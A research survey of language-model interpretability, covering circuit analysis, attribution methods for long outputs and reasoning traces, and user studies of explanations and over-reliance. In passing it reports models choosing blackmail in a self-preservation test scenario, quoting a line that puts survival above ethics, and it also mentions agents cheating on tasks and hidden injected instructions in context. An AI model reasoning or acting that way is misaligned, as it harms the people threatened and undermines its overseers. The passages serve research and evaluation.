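In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) tried to explain one ability as thoroughly as possible. They mainly studied Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152 attention heads (36 layers of 32). Each prompt lists up to twelve sentences, each followed by an arrow and one of two invented labels. Complaints might be labeled "bar", for instance, and descriptions of pleasant evenings "foo". The prompt ends with an unlabeled sentence, and the model has to supply the label.

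According to Gao and Gao, the model does this as follows:

1. About 20 heads in the middle layers, called writers, copy the class of each sentence to the label that follows it. The label's vector then records both which label it is and what kind of sentence it followed.
2. Two heads determine the class of the last sentence.
3. About 90 heads in the upper layers, called readers, compare this class with the classes stored at the labels and copy the labels that match.
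4. Heads and feed-forward blocks in the last layers turn what the readers have collected into a score for each possible answer.

Sixteen early heads detect whether any label has appeared twice. If none has, the readers direct most of their attention to the first token of the prompt and copy nothing useful. This helps explain why the model is right only about 20% of the time with one example per class, but 96% of the time with six. The readers favour recent examples, but about two dozen heads, called brakes, counteract this by lowering the score of whichever label came last.

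Gao and Gao took pairs of prompts that differ in one place, copied internal activity from one prompt to the other, and checked whether the answer changed. Swapping the labels affected the answer through the values, the information that attention copies from a token, while replacing a sentence with one from the other class affected it through the keys, which help determine which tokens attention copies from.

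### How much do the named heads explain?

Gao and Gao then kept only the heads they had named and replaced the output of every other head with its output on a different prompt that used the same labels. They measured the margin, the logarithm of how many times more likely the model considers the right label than the wrong one. A margin of 2 means about seven times. The results were roughly:

| Heads kept | Margin with labels such as "foo" and "bar" | Margin with labels such as "zorp" and "quil" |
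|---|---|---|
| All 1,152 | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 named heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 189 named heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |

Gao and Gao summarise the result for 79 heads as about 60% of the margin for both kinds of label, though in this test it was closer to half for the first kind. Keeping a random set of about the same size did no better than keeping none. A later search for heads that matter when the labels are real words, such as "animal" and "food", found the other 110.

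The 189-head circuit, which contains about a sixth of the model's heads, outperformed the whole model. Gao and Gao take this as a sign that the circuit is complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. But the faithfulness criterion of Wang and colleagues requires a circuit to perform about as well as the model, not better. By that standard, the 79-head circuit came closer, missing the model's margin by 0.28 and 0.47, compared with 0.89 and 1.26 for the 189-head circuit. The larger circuit outperforms the model because many of the heads it leaves out reduce the model's confidence in the right answer. An explanation that omits these heads accounts for the right answer but not for the model's limited confidence in it.

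The test is also narrow. It replaced only attention heads, and only at the last token, so the model had already stored the examples normally. The result depends heavily on the replacement values. When Gao and Gao used averages over ordinary text, the named heads did no better than random ones.

No single reader or brake was necessary. Removing the most important reader reduced the margin by only 0.09, while removing 20 together reduced it by 0.74. Gao and Gao attribute this to the limited output of each head. No head directly contributes more than 0.2 to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 requires at least seven heads. In practice, when the researchers reversed the classes, 14 heads accounted for half of the change, and 46 were needed for 80%.

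Limited output is only part of the explanation, though. For one kind of label, removing 17 of the 20 reader heads lowered the margin by 0.89, and quadrupling the output of the other three recovered only about half of the loss. The removed heads apparently carried information that these three lacked.

Gao and Gao therefore describe populations of heads rather than a minimal set. Any finite set of heads that passes a test still contains at least one subset-minimal set that also passes, since one can keep removing heads until no smaller selection works. But such a set could be large, and there could be many of them. Gao and Gao also did not check whether individual heads become necessary once others are gone, which is how Wang and colleagues define minimality.

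The sixteen heads that detect repeated labels account for only about half of the signal that activates the readers, and Gao and Gao don't know where the rest comes from. They also fitted a formula for each reader's attention to matching labels. It worked for prompts with twelve examples but overestimated the attention for more than 90% of heads with eighteen.

More encouragingly, an explanation of one fixed task can evidently grow much more slowly than the model. On a similar task, Gao and Gao found 70 readers in a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 103 in one with 8 billion. The larger model had 13 times as many parameters but only about half again as many readers, even though the researchers checked more of its heads. But larger models can do many more tasks, and this account covers only the choice between two labels after short examples.

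### Models designed to be easier to explain

The weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues have much smaller circuits and are the best evidence that explanations don't have to be so large. The circuit for closing a Python string with the matching quotation mark has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double ones. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

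Gao and colleagues describe this circuit completely, but they don't explain everything its parts do. The two neurons and the attention head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The other 32 presumably serve other purposes. Each of the three circuits they studied by hand took a researcher about a day, and they chose the three tasks because their circuits looked simple.

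For a model of a given total size, removing more weights made the circuits smaller and easier to read but the predictions worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. They have begun training sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with connections that translate between the two, so that the sparse model can help explain the ordinary one. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) notes the extra computation that sparse training requires and extracts circuits from ordinary trained models instead.

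*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines weights one by one, which comes closer to measuring coverage of the whole model. It finds that one can explain a large fraction of the parameters in sparse models but not in ordinary ones. That fraction includes the zero weights, which make up the vast majority and need no explanation. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights also had an explanation, which is more informative.

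*Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* reproduces the main results of Gao and colleagues but presents evidence that the circuits differ from the computations the models perform. This is a risk because the search looks for any small set of parts that can do the task, and the model may normally do it another way. Gao and colleagues showed that deleting a circuit badly damages performance, so the parts matter, but it is harder to show that they work together as the explanation describes.

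### Can AI agents produce the explanations?

If every circuit takes days of expert work, covering a whole model would need far more researchers than exist. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tested whether an AI agent could do part of the job. They gave it the components of six circuits, each with 8 to 64 attention heads, that human researchers had already explained. The agent, built on the 2025 model Claude Opus 4.1, had to work out what each component did. It proposed hypotheses, designed prompts and ran experiments, making about 14 tool calls per component and 6,382 in total. Another language model compared its conclusions with the published ones.

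The agent often agreed with the human researchers, but so did a much simpler system in which the same model read a fixed set of experimental results once and wrote down its conclusions. Being able to design its own experiments gave the agent no consistent advantage.

Haklay and colleagues also found reasons to distrust the comparison. Some of the human explanations were doubtful. For example, earlier researchers had described one head as attending to the previous token, but on 150 ordinary texts, that token received the most attention only 42% of the time. The AI model had also memorised at least one of the answers. When asked about the circuit of Wang and colleagues, it listed the heads and their roles without being given any experimental results. It had not mentioned recognising the task while working on it.

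Haklay and colleagues tested how much the systems relied on memory by mixing increasing amounts of scrambled data into the experimental results. Performance fell sharply once more than 70% of each result was scrambled, so the systems were using at least some of the evidence. Performance hardly changed below that level, which could mean that the systems were relying on memory or that they could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

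They then developed a test that needs no human answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions, so a good explanation should group interchangeable heads together. On a scale from −1 to 1, the human groupings for Wang and colleagues' circuit scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03 and random ones averaged −0.28. For the largest circuit, with 64 heads, even the agent's best attempt scored −0.09, compared with 0.17 for the human grouping.

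Newer models may well do better, but they will still be hard to check, partly because they will have more answers to memorise as researchers publish more circuits. The interchange test also checks only whether an agent has grouped the heads sensibly, so an agent could group them correctly and still describe them falsely. The agent also started from circuits that humans had already chosen, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether it could find all the parts of a new circuit.

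### The labour of reading

Producing an explanation and understanding it can take very different amounts of work. A computer can draw an attribution graph without human help, but a person then has to interpret it. Lindsey and colleagues report that, when the method works, a trained person can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours. Checking the findings can take longer, and all this work explains only a single token. The circuit for learning from examples took a long series of experiments to find, but a reader can follow its main steps in a few minutes.

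AI can also do some of the reading. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* groups the features in an attribution graph by how they respond to a set of related prompts. For two circuits about capital cities, the grouped graphs had an average replacement score of 0.53 and a completeness score of 0.83. The grouping removes much of the manual sorting, but the groups still need names, and a name is usually less precise than the features it covers. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders also write the descriptions, but they produce hundreds of tokens per activation, so people still have a great deal to read.

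Ameisen and colleagues suggest that it may one day be enough for AI systems to understand the features. People would then read only a summary and have to trust that it was accurate and left out nothing important. Even experts mislabel features. When the researchers studied how Haiku adds two numbers, they thought that one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could find such mistakes because they could test all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. There is no comparable list of every request that a model might refuse, so a wrong label on a feature involved in refusals would be much harder to detect.

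## What changes when the output runs to thousands of words?

Researchers designed most explanation methods for a single label or next token. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a language model's output as its most probable token. But people now use these models to write essays, reason at length and act as agents that use tools over many steps and leave a log. Each token in such a text can depend on the whole prompt and on everything the model has written so far.

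Take a 1,000-token prompt and a 2,000-token answer. The first token of the answer can depend on 1,000 earlier tokens, the second on 1,001 and the last on 2,999. The number of possible links is

2,000 × 1,000 + (2,000 × 1,999) / 2 = 3,999,000

Spending one second on each link would take 46 days without a break. Doubling both lengths roughly quadruples the number of links. A reply of 131,072 tokens, the longest that Qwen4-Max can write, would have about 8.7 billion. An attribution graph covers only one token, so the 2,000-token answer would need 2,000 graphs.

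Grouping tokens into sentences greatly reduces the number of links. If the prompt has 50 sentences and the answer has 100, there are 100 × 50 + (100 × 99) / 2 = 9,950 links, which would take less than three hours at the same speed. But the grouping hides which words mattered. A score for "The applicant has not missed a payment" doesn't show that "not" made the difference, and if two words push the answer in opposite directions, their sentence may score close to zero. Grouping also omits links between tokens in the same sentence, and at 20 tokens per sentence, the answer has 19,000 of them.

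### Tracing an answer to its context

People often give a language model an article or a set of documents and ask a question about them. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, find the parts of this context that led to the answer:

1. Split the context into sentences.
2. Remove a random selection of them, on average about half.
3. Calculate how likely the model would be to write its original answer from what is left.
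4. Repeat this at least 32 times, with different selections.
5. Fit a simple formula that predicts the answer's likelihood by adding up a score for each remaining sentence. The fitting favours formulas in which most scores are zero.

The model doesn't have to write any new answers, which saves time. For a question about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough to show that two of the 98 sentences in the context were mainly responsible for the answer.

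Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores on two small models and three data sets. They removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the answer's probability fell, then checked whether the scores could rank random sets of sentences by the effect of removing them. With 32 runs, ContextCite did at least as well as the alternatives, which included attention weights and removing one sentence at a time.

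Removing many sentences at once also helps detect sentences that duplicate each other. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the model repeats it if given either one. Removing one sentence at a time gives both a score of zero, because the other is still there. If each sentence is instead removed at random half the time, the model always states the fact when the first sentence is present and states it half the time when that sentence is absent, so each sentence scores ½. These scores correctly predict that the fact will disappear if both sentences are removed, but they wrongly predict that removing one will halve its probability.

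ContextCite looks for the sentences that caused a model to make a statement, and those sentences may not support it. If the model misreads a sentence, ContextCite should identify that sentence, while someone looking for supporting evidence would find none. This is useful for security. When attackers hid instructions in the context, ContextCite ranked those instructions as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

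A user can also have ContextCite attribute a single statement in a long answer. ContextCite then treats the earlier part of the answer as given. If that part already mentions a fact, the model can repeat it without the context, so the original source may get a low score for the second mention. *CiteEval* (2025), a method for evaluating citations, has a separate category for sentences that derive only from earlier sentences in the answer, alongside categories for the user's question, the retrieved documents and the model's own knowledge.

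A faster successor, from Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry's *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), avoids the repeated runs by learning how well each attention head's weights predict the effect of removing text. This learning takes about 64,000 runs of the model but is done only once. Explaining a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run, and the scores are about as good as those from dozens of removals. The method can also trace an answer to the model's own reasoning.

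### From paragraphs to words

Scores for sentences may be too coarse, while scoring every word takes many more runs. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, use a method called MExGen to get detail only where it seems to matter:

1. Split the input into large units, such as paragraphs or sentences.
2. Change a few units at a time, run the model and measure how much its output differs from the original.
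3. Use these differences to score each unit.
4. Split the highest-scoring units into phrases or words, leave the others whole and score everything again.

Suppose the input has 50 sentences of 20 words each. The first round scores the 50 sentences. If the second round splits the top two sentences into words, it scores 88 units (40 words and the other 48 sentences). The total is 138 scores, compared with 1,000 for scoring every word.

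To test the scores, Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the highest-scoring parts of the input, up to 20% of it, and measured the effect on the output. On one set of news summaries, a version of MExGen scored 14.7 and the standard SHAP method for text scored 10.7. The gap was smaller on questions about short passages, where MExGen scored 61.2 and SHAP scored 59.4. They also surveyed 88 machine learning practitioners, who showed no significant preference between explanations with and without the finer detail.

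The saving depends on choosing the right units to split. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies MExGen to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and splits only the top-ranked sentence. This approach would miss a decisive word in the second-ranked sentence, or one whose effect is canceled out by another word in the same sentence.

### Inputs that matter only together

The methods above mostly give each part of the input its own score. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, show what this can miss with a film review that contains the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately treat both "never" and "fails" as positive. In an idealised version, where the model gives +1 for praise and −1 for criticism, the scores would be:

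| Words kept | Remaining text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| both | Her acting never fails to impress | +1 |
| "fails" only | Her acting fails to impress | −1 |
| "never" only | Her acting never to impress | −1 |
| neither | Her acting to impress | +1 |

Adding "never" raises the score by 2 if "fails" is present and lowers it by 2 if it is absent. Each word has an average effect of zero. The whole effect comes from the two words in combination, and researchers call this joint effect an interaction.

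Searching for interactions one by one soon becomes impractical. A text with 100 words has about 79 million sets of up to five words, and earlier methods could handle only about 20 inputs. SPEX can handle about 1,000 because it assumes that few interactions matter and that each involves only a few inputs. It works as follows:

1. Hide different combinations of words and record the model's output for each. The combinations come from error-correcting codes, which engineers use to recover messages from noisy signals.
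2. Look for regular changes in the output. Each important interaction leaves its own pattern of rises and falls, so the program can decode which words are involved.
3. Combine the interactions into a formula that predicts the model's output when any selection of words is hidden.

Kang and colleagues found that, on long inputs, this formula predicted the outputs up to 20% better than methods without interactions. On one set of questions, the interactions also matched the evidence that annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) questions this comparison because the annotators listed the pieces of evidence without showing how they fit together. The match therefore suggests that SPEX found the right evidence, but not that it combined the evidence correctly.

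SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for 100 inputs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many for an equally faithful explanation. Butler and colleagues found that when a set of inputs matters, smaller sets within it usually matter too. They therefore hide random words, train a collection of decision trees to imitate the model's outputs, and read the interactions off the trees, which are good at finding interactions that build on smaller ones. The idealised review would be a difficult case, since neither word has an average effect that could help the trees find the pair. In the two tasks they checked, however, over 80% of the next-smaller sets within important interactions were important too.

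About 200 terms were enough for a faithful explanation, which is very few compared with the number of possible interactions but still far too many for most readers.

The trees may also differ from the model they imitate. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki et al., 2026) presents a method that extracts interactions from trees faster and can correct for this difference. It had lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 data sets. But the correction becomes less reliable as the number of inputs grows and as interactions involve more of them, so Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 inputs. For a long text, the explanation will therefore usually describe the trees, and its accuracy will depend on how well they imitate the model.

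### Which sentences steer a chain of reasoning?

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied 20 chains of thought, or reasoning traces, from a 14-billion-parameter model on difficult maths problems. The traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. To measure how much a sentence mattered, the researchers did the following:

1. Cut the trace just before the sentence and let the model continue 100 times.
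2. Keep the continuations that begin with a sentence of a different meaning.
3. Let the model continue another 100 times from just after the original sentence.
4. Compare the final answers in the two groups. The more they differ, the more the sentence mattered.

The second group for one sentence can serve as the first group for the next, so a trace of 144 sentences needs about 14,400 continuations. If they average half the length of the trace, the model has to write about 30 million tokens to explain a trace of 4,208 tokens.

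The most influential sentences tended to make plans or express doubts about earlier steps. Calculations were the most common kind of sentence but mattered less, probably because the model would have done them anyway once it had a plan. In one problem, the model had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20. In sentence 13, it decided to convert the number to decimal instead, and its chance of reaching the right answer, 19, rose sharply. (The first 6 is 110 in binary, so it takes up only three bits.)

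An older test stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer at once. It misses the importance of sentence 13 because the model hasn't yet done the conversion. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) also objects that forced answers undervalue steps that help only indirectly. Forced answers may still help find when a model has settled on an answer, which is how *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) uses them. Someone who wants to know only why the model gave its answer could perhaps ignore everything after that point.

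Bogdan and colleagues also measured which sentences received the most attention from later ones, and what happened when they blocked attention to a sentence. Both sets of results correlated only weakly, at about 0.2, with those from the repeated continuations. The researchers regard this as meaningful support because the methods measure partly different things. But with a correlation this low, the sentences ranked as most important could easily differ between methods.

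### Ideas that come back, and influences that spread

Removing a sentence from a reasoning trace may have little effect because the model writes the same idea again later, much as backup heads take over from disabled ones. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept removing an idea until it stayed out of the rest of the trace. They tested four models in a scenario where the model could blackmail someone by threatening to expose an affair. Self-preservation statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after one to four removals, and their absence made almost no difference to the decision. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect. A short explanation based on the self-preservation statements would therefore have been plausible but probably wrong.

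Some influences on a model's answer are spread across many sentences. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, and selected reasoning traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied the beginning of each trace into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish. The more of the trace they copied, the more often the model chose the wrong answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint seems to have biased many small choices along the way. For example, the model wrote "Wait", a common sign that it is about to reconsider, 30% less often when it had a hint. A list of the five most important sentences would miss most of an influence like this.

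Generating repeated continuations also takes a lot of compute. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) keep the original trace, remove one sentence at a time and measure how much less likely each later sentence becomes. One run gives the effect on all later sentences, so about 150 runs would score all 9,950 links in the earlier example. On a set of school maths problems, these scores predicted the effects of removals up to 15% to 30% better, depending on the model, than the attention-blocking method from *Thought Anchors*.

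Wei and colleagues explain that their method measures only what made these particular sentences likely, while repeated continuations show what else the model might have written. If removing one sentence makes another unlikely, the model might still have reached the same conclusion in different words. Removing one sentence at a time also misses cases where either of two sentences would have been enough, though a version with twice as many runs also removes some pairs.

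### Searching many transcripts

An agent's log contains tool results as well as the model's own text, and a developer may have thousands of logs. In 2025 the research lab Transluce released Docent, a tool that uses language models to summarise such logs and search them for behaviour the user describes in ordinary words, such as cheating on a task. The user can also change a step and rerun the agent from there, which tests what caused the behaviour better than a summary alone. But the search can miss relevant passages, and a developer who reads only the results won't notice.

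Another way to summarise many transcripts is to group similar sentences. Macar and colleagues had a model decide whether to interview job candidates, and collected 500 reasoning traces for each version of a CV. The versions differed only in the candidate's name, which suggested a gender and ethnicity. For each CV, they sorted the sentences into 32 groups by meaning and measured how each group changed the chance of an interview. Sentences that described the candidate as overqualified often led to a rejection. The researchers could also check which kinds of sentence appeared more often for which candidates. This can reveal a bias that isn't stated in any single trace, but a rare, serious fault could be missed if it is grouped with harmless sentences.

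### What does "why this output?" mean?

For a loan decision, "Why this output?" usually means "Why was it no?" For a long text, the question is ambiguous. Suppose the bank's language model writes a letter to explain a refusal. The applicant could be asking about several things:

| Question | What to compare | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Content: why does the letter mention recent credit applications? | Letters with and without this point, however they phrase it | The application lists five of them |
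| Wording: why does it say "unfortunately"? | This word and its alternatives | The bank told the model to be polite |
| Order: why do debts come first? | Letters with the same points in a different order | Debts come first on the application form |
| Sample: why this letter? | Many letters written from the same prompt | Partly chance |

Language models usually choose each token partly at random. If a model writes 100 letters from the same application and 30 mention the applicant's postcode, nothing in the application explains why a particular letter is one of the 30. An explanation can show only why the rate is 30% rather than, say, 5%.

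MExGen shows that the scores given to parts of the input depend on how changes in the output are measured. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used either the probability of the exact original text or the new text's similarity in meaning, and these measures ranked parts of the input differently. Practitioners in their survey thought the scores based on meaning explained summaries better, although automated tests had not shown this advantage. The practitioners may have cared more about the content of the summaries than the exact wording.

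A more specific question can make the explanation much shorter. In the earlier example, the number of links to consider falls as follows:

| Question | Possible links |
|---|---|
| Why did the model write each token? | 3,999,000 |
| Why did it write each sentence? | 9,950 |
| Why did it write the 60th sentence? | 109 |
| Which sentences in the prompt led to the 60th? | 50 |

If ContextCite's results are typical, only a handful of the last 50 will matter much. The theorem about complex outputs doesn't rule this out either, because it applies only to explanations that predict the whole reply. But asking about the 60th sentence takes the previous 59 as given. If the reader also asks why the model wrote each of those, the number of links rises to 4,770.

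### Proofs that leave nothing out

In mathematics written by AI, a complete account may not answer the reader's question. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier results, so a checked proof omits no step. But Terence Tao and other Fields Medalists argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026) that solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding.

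A mathematician may want to know which idea makes a model's proof work and whether that idea could solve other problems. The answer might fit in a paragraph, but a proof checker doesn't identify which of the proof's thousands of steps contain the idea. The proof also explains why the theorem is true but not why the model chose this approach over another. To learn that, researchers would have to study how the model arrived at the proof, including the attempts it abandoned.

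## Do selected explanations inform people or mislead them?

Most arguments about shorter explanations rest on assumptions about readers, and researchers have tested some of these in experiments. The results depend on what the experimenters measure, because an explanation can help people understand a model without helping them make better decisions, and it can raise their trust without doing either. A common problem is over-reliance, or following a model's advice when it is wrong.

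### How much should a music recommender explain?

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, built a music recommender and explained it in different ways to 17 people without a background in computer science. The recommender found the 15 listeners, out of about 200,000, whose taste was closest to the participant's, and picked artists they listened to. It then used 100 decision trees to predict which of those artists' songs the participant would like. Participants heard up to eight songs, read printed explanations of how the system had chosen them, and said after each song why they thought the system had chosen it.

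The researchers varied completeness and soundness separately. They defined completeness as how much of the system an explanation described, and soundness as how truthfully it described each part, which is close to faithfulness. They lowered soundness by replacing the 100 trees with one tree, or with a rule about one feature such as loudness. They lowered completeness by showing fewer of the similar listeners and leaving out an overview of the whole process.

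| Explanation of the song choice | Information about the rest of the system | Participants' understanding |
|---|---|---|
| A sample of the real trees | Most | Three of the four best scores |
| One simpler tree | Some | Mostly near the bottom |
| A sample of the real trees | Least | Among the worst |
| A one-feature rule | Most | Second-best average |

People did better when they had the overview, whether or not the song explanation was simplified, although Kulesza and colleagues had expected the version in the second row to strike the best balance. Participants who saw the real trees had more trouble, expressing uncertainty or asking for more detail about twice as often as the others (7.0 times per person, compared with 3.3). With only four or five people in each group, the study is too small to settle anything, and its results are only a guide to what to look for.

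The one-feature rule is the closest of the four to a selective explanation, and the researchers compare it to what commercial recommenders offer. The people who received it were the most positive that the explanations were worth the effort, but the three people who trusted the explanations least were also in this group. One of them couldn't understand why the sheets kept mentioning loudness and never energy.

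Participants were poor judges of what an explanation left out. All 17 assumed at some point that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, although everyone had a full list of its inputs. The people with the one-feature rule and the overview rated their explanations as slightly more sound than complete, when the explanations were actually more complete than sound.

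### Does length make an explanation harder to use?

Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, measured the effect of an explanation's length more precisely. They invented rules about which foods or medicines suited various aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants read the rules and checked whether a recommendation followed from them. The researchers recruited 600 people and analysed the answers of the 452 who passed a practice test.

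People took 3.3 to 3.8 seconds longer for each extra line of rules, so a ten-line explanation took them almost half a minute longer than a two-line one. They also liked the longer explanations less. People's accuracy fell only slightly as explanations got longer, perhaps because the researchers had told them to put accuracy before speed. The drop was statistically significant for the medicine rules but not for the food rules.

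A follow-up, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), recruited 900 people and analysed data from 367. An extra line slowed participants by only about one second, while each new concept they had to learn slowed them by about six. This time, length had no significant effect on accuracy. The kind of question affected accuracy more. Some questions asked participants to work out the recommendation from the rules, and others asked whether changing one fact would change whether a recommendation was right. In the experiment on length, the odds of a correct answer were four to five times lower for the second kind. Rejected loan applicants usually have the second kind of question, so a bank should probably tell them which changes would help instead of expecting them to work this out from its rules.

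These results probably understate the difficulty for ordinary readers. The follow-up excluded 59% of its recruits, mostly for failing the practice questions, and its length experiment tested at most ten lines of rules. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to work out the outputs of simple models by hand. They also found that people made more mistakes as the number of operations grew.

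### When seeing the workings makes errors harder to notice

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can see how a model works catch more of its mistakes. In the study, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model multiplied each of an apartment's features by a fixed weight and added up the results. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two features or eight, but the researchers chose apartments for which both versions nearly always gave the same prediction.

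People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model and saw no weights followed theirs. They could have done better by following the model more closely, because it was more accurate than they were.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who saw the weights corrected this error less than people who didn't. The difference came and went as the researchers changed the procedure:

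| Experiment | Participants | Procedure | Did people who saw the weights correct the error less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices typical of the whole country | yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates before seeing the model | no |
| 4 | 800 | Some people received a warning that the apartment was unusual | yes without the warning, no with it |

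Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In the first two experiments, people may also have stuck too closely to their own guess of the model's prediction. Those who had seen the weights guessed more accurately, and therefore higher.

The eight weights were a complete explanation of a very simple model, yet the people who saw them made the worst price estimates of any group with a model in the first two experiments. The model made its mistake because it did not account for the number of bathrooms relative to bedrooms, so even a complete list of what it used would have left this out. One sentence about what was abnormal in the case helped more, which fits Miller's account of how people choose what to mention.

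Transparency was still useful to the researchers, who had more time. They found the model's weakness by reading its weights, then designed the unusual apartments to exploit it.

### Greying out irrelevant words

Lai and colleagues tested their selective explanations, which grey out the words that readers would consider irrelevant, in two experiments with 118 and 161 people. Participants judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI system that was wrong about half of them.

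The best result came from the second experiment, in which a panel of similar people chose the relevant words. When each participant saw a different random set of reviews, selection raised participants' accuracy from 74.6% to 81.8% and reduced how often they followed the AI's wrong predictions from 44.4% to 31.5%. These figures imply that they followed its right predictions about as often as before, roughly 94% to 95% of the time, so they had become better at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

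However, this comparison involved only about 80 people. When everyone saw the same 20 reviews, neither experiment showed a significant improvement in accuracy or over-reliance. In the first experiment, most of the mistakes were on two of the reviews, so Lai and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from those results. The benefit seems promising but not yet reliable.

The selection worked by adding human knowledge about film reviews. The panel knew which words make a review positive, and its choices removed many of the words that had misled the AI. When the AI was wrong, the share of highlighted words that pointed to the right answer rose from 35.9% to 43.5% after selection. Removing those words also meant that the explanation described the AI's own reasoning less fully. Lai and colleagues doubt that selection would work as well if the people choosing the words knew little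 about the task. Most loan applicants know little about what predicts repayment, so a selection that follows their judgement might not help them spot a bank's errors.

### Conversations and explanations by language models

In tests of TalkToModel, Slack and colleagues found that 73% of healthcare workers would use it over existing systems to understand a model that predicts disease, and that 85% of machine learning professionals found it easier to use. These figures show that people like to ask questions in ordinary language, but not that they then rely on the model only when they should.

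*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested this with 306 people who judged ten loan applications. They first decided on each application by themselves, then saw the advice of an AI that was right 70% of the time and could change their decision. One group received no explanations. The second had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, and the third could get the same explanations by choosing questions in a scripted chat. For the fourth group, the chat focused on the factors that the participants had considered most important. The fifth could ask anything of a GPT-4 assistant that drew on the same explanations.

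| Explanation | Kept their own right answer when the AI was wrong | Switched when the AI was right and they were wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 35% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 29% | 50% | 65% |
| Scripted chat | 23% | 60% | 67% |
| Chat about the participant's own factors | 26% | 52% | 64% |
| Language model | 11% | 48% | 63% |

Every kind of explanation made people more willing to abandon a right answer, and the language model had the strongest effect. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and all five did worse than the AI alone. People who talked to the language model were also worse at identifying which factors influenced the AI than the other groups given explanations, although they spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 22 for people without explanations. The researchers suspect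 that a fluent conversation gives people an illusion of understanding. They added the language model group after registering their study plan, so this comparison needs repeating.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found a similar result without a conversation. They asked 320 people to predict either whether someone's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and most also saw an explanation it had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations had no significant effect on accuracy. They made people follow the AI somewhat more often, whether it was right or wrong. An exploratory analysis suggested that the more persuasive explanations made it harder for people to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

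*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also found that explanations made people more likely to accept a language model's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources increased reliance on right answers but reduced it on wrong ones. Readers can use sources to check an answer, whereas an explanation may only make it sound better.

The strongest evidence that explanations inform people comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People who saw only the AI's answer were right 48.5% of the time, and those who also saw its explanation were right 72.5% of the time. The group that saw explanations rejected 47.5% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 27.5% for the other group, and accepted more of its right ones. Judging from these figures, the AI was right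 about 60% of the time, so people with explanations did better than the AI, which rarely happens in such experiments. Explanations by human experts helped much less, raising accuracy only to 55.5%.

The most likely reason for the difference is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to check the argument, so a reader can follow the explanation step by step and find where it goes wrong. Someone who reads that a student will fail because of poor health and little study time can't check the claim in the same way, because it depends on patterns in data they haven't seen. Explanations of loan decisions are more like the student example.

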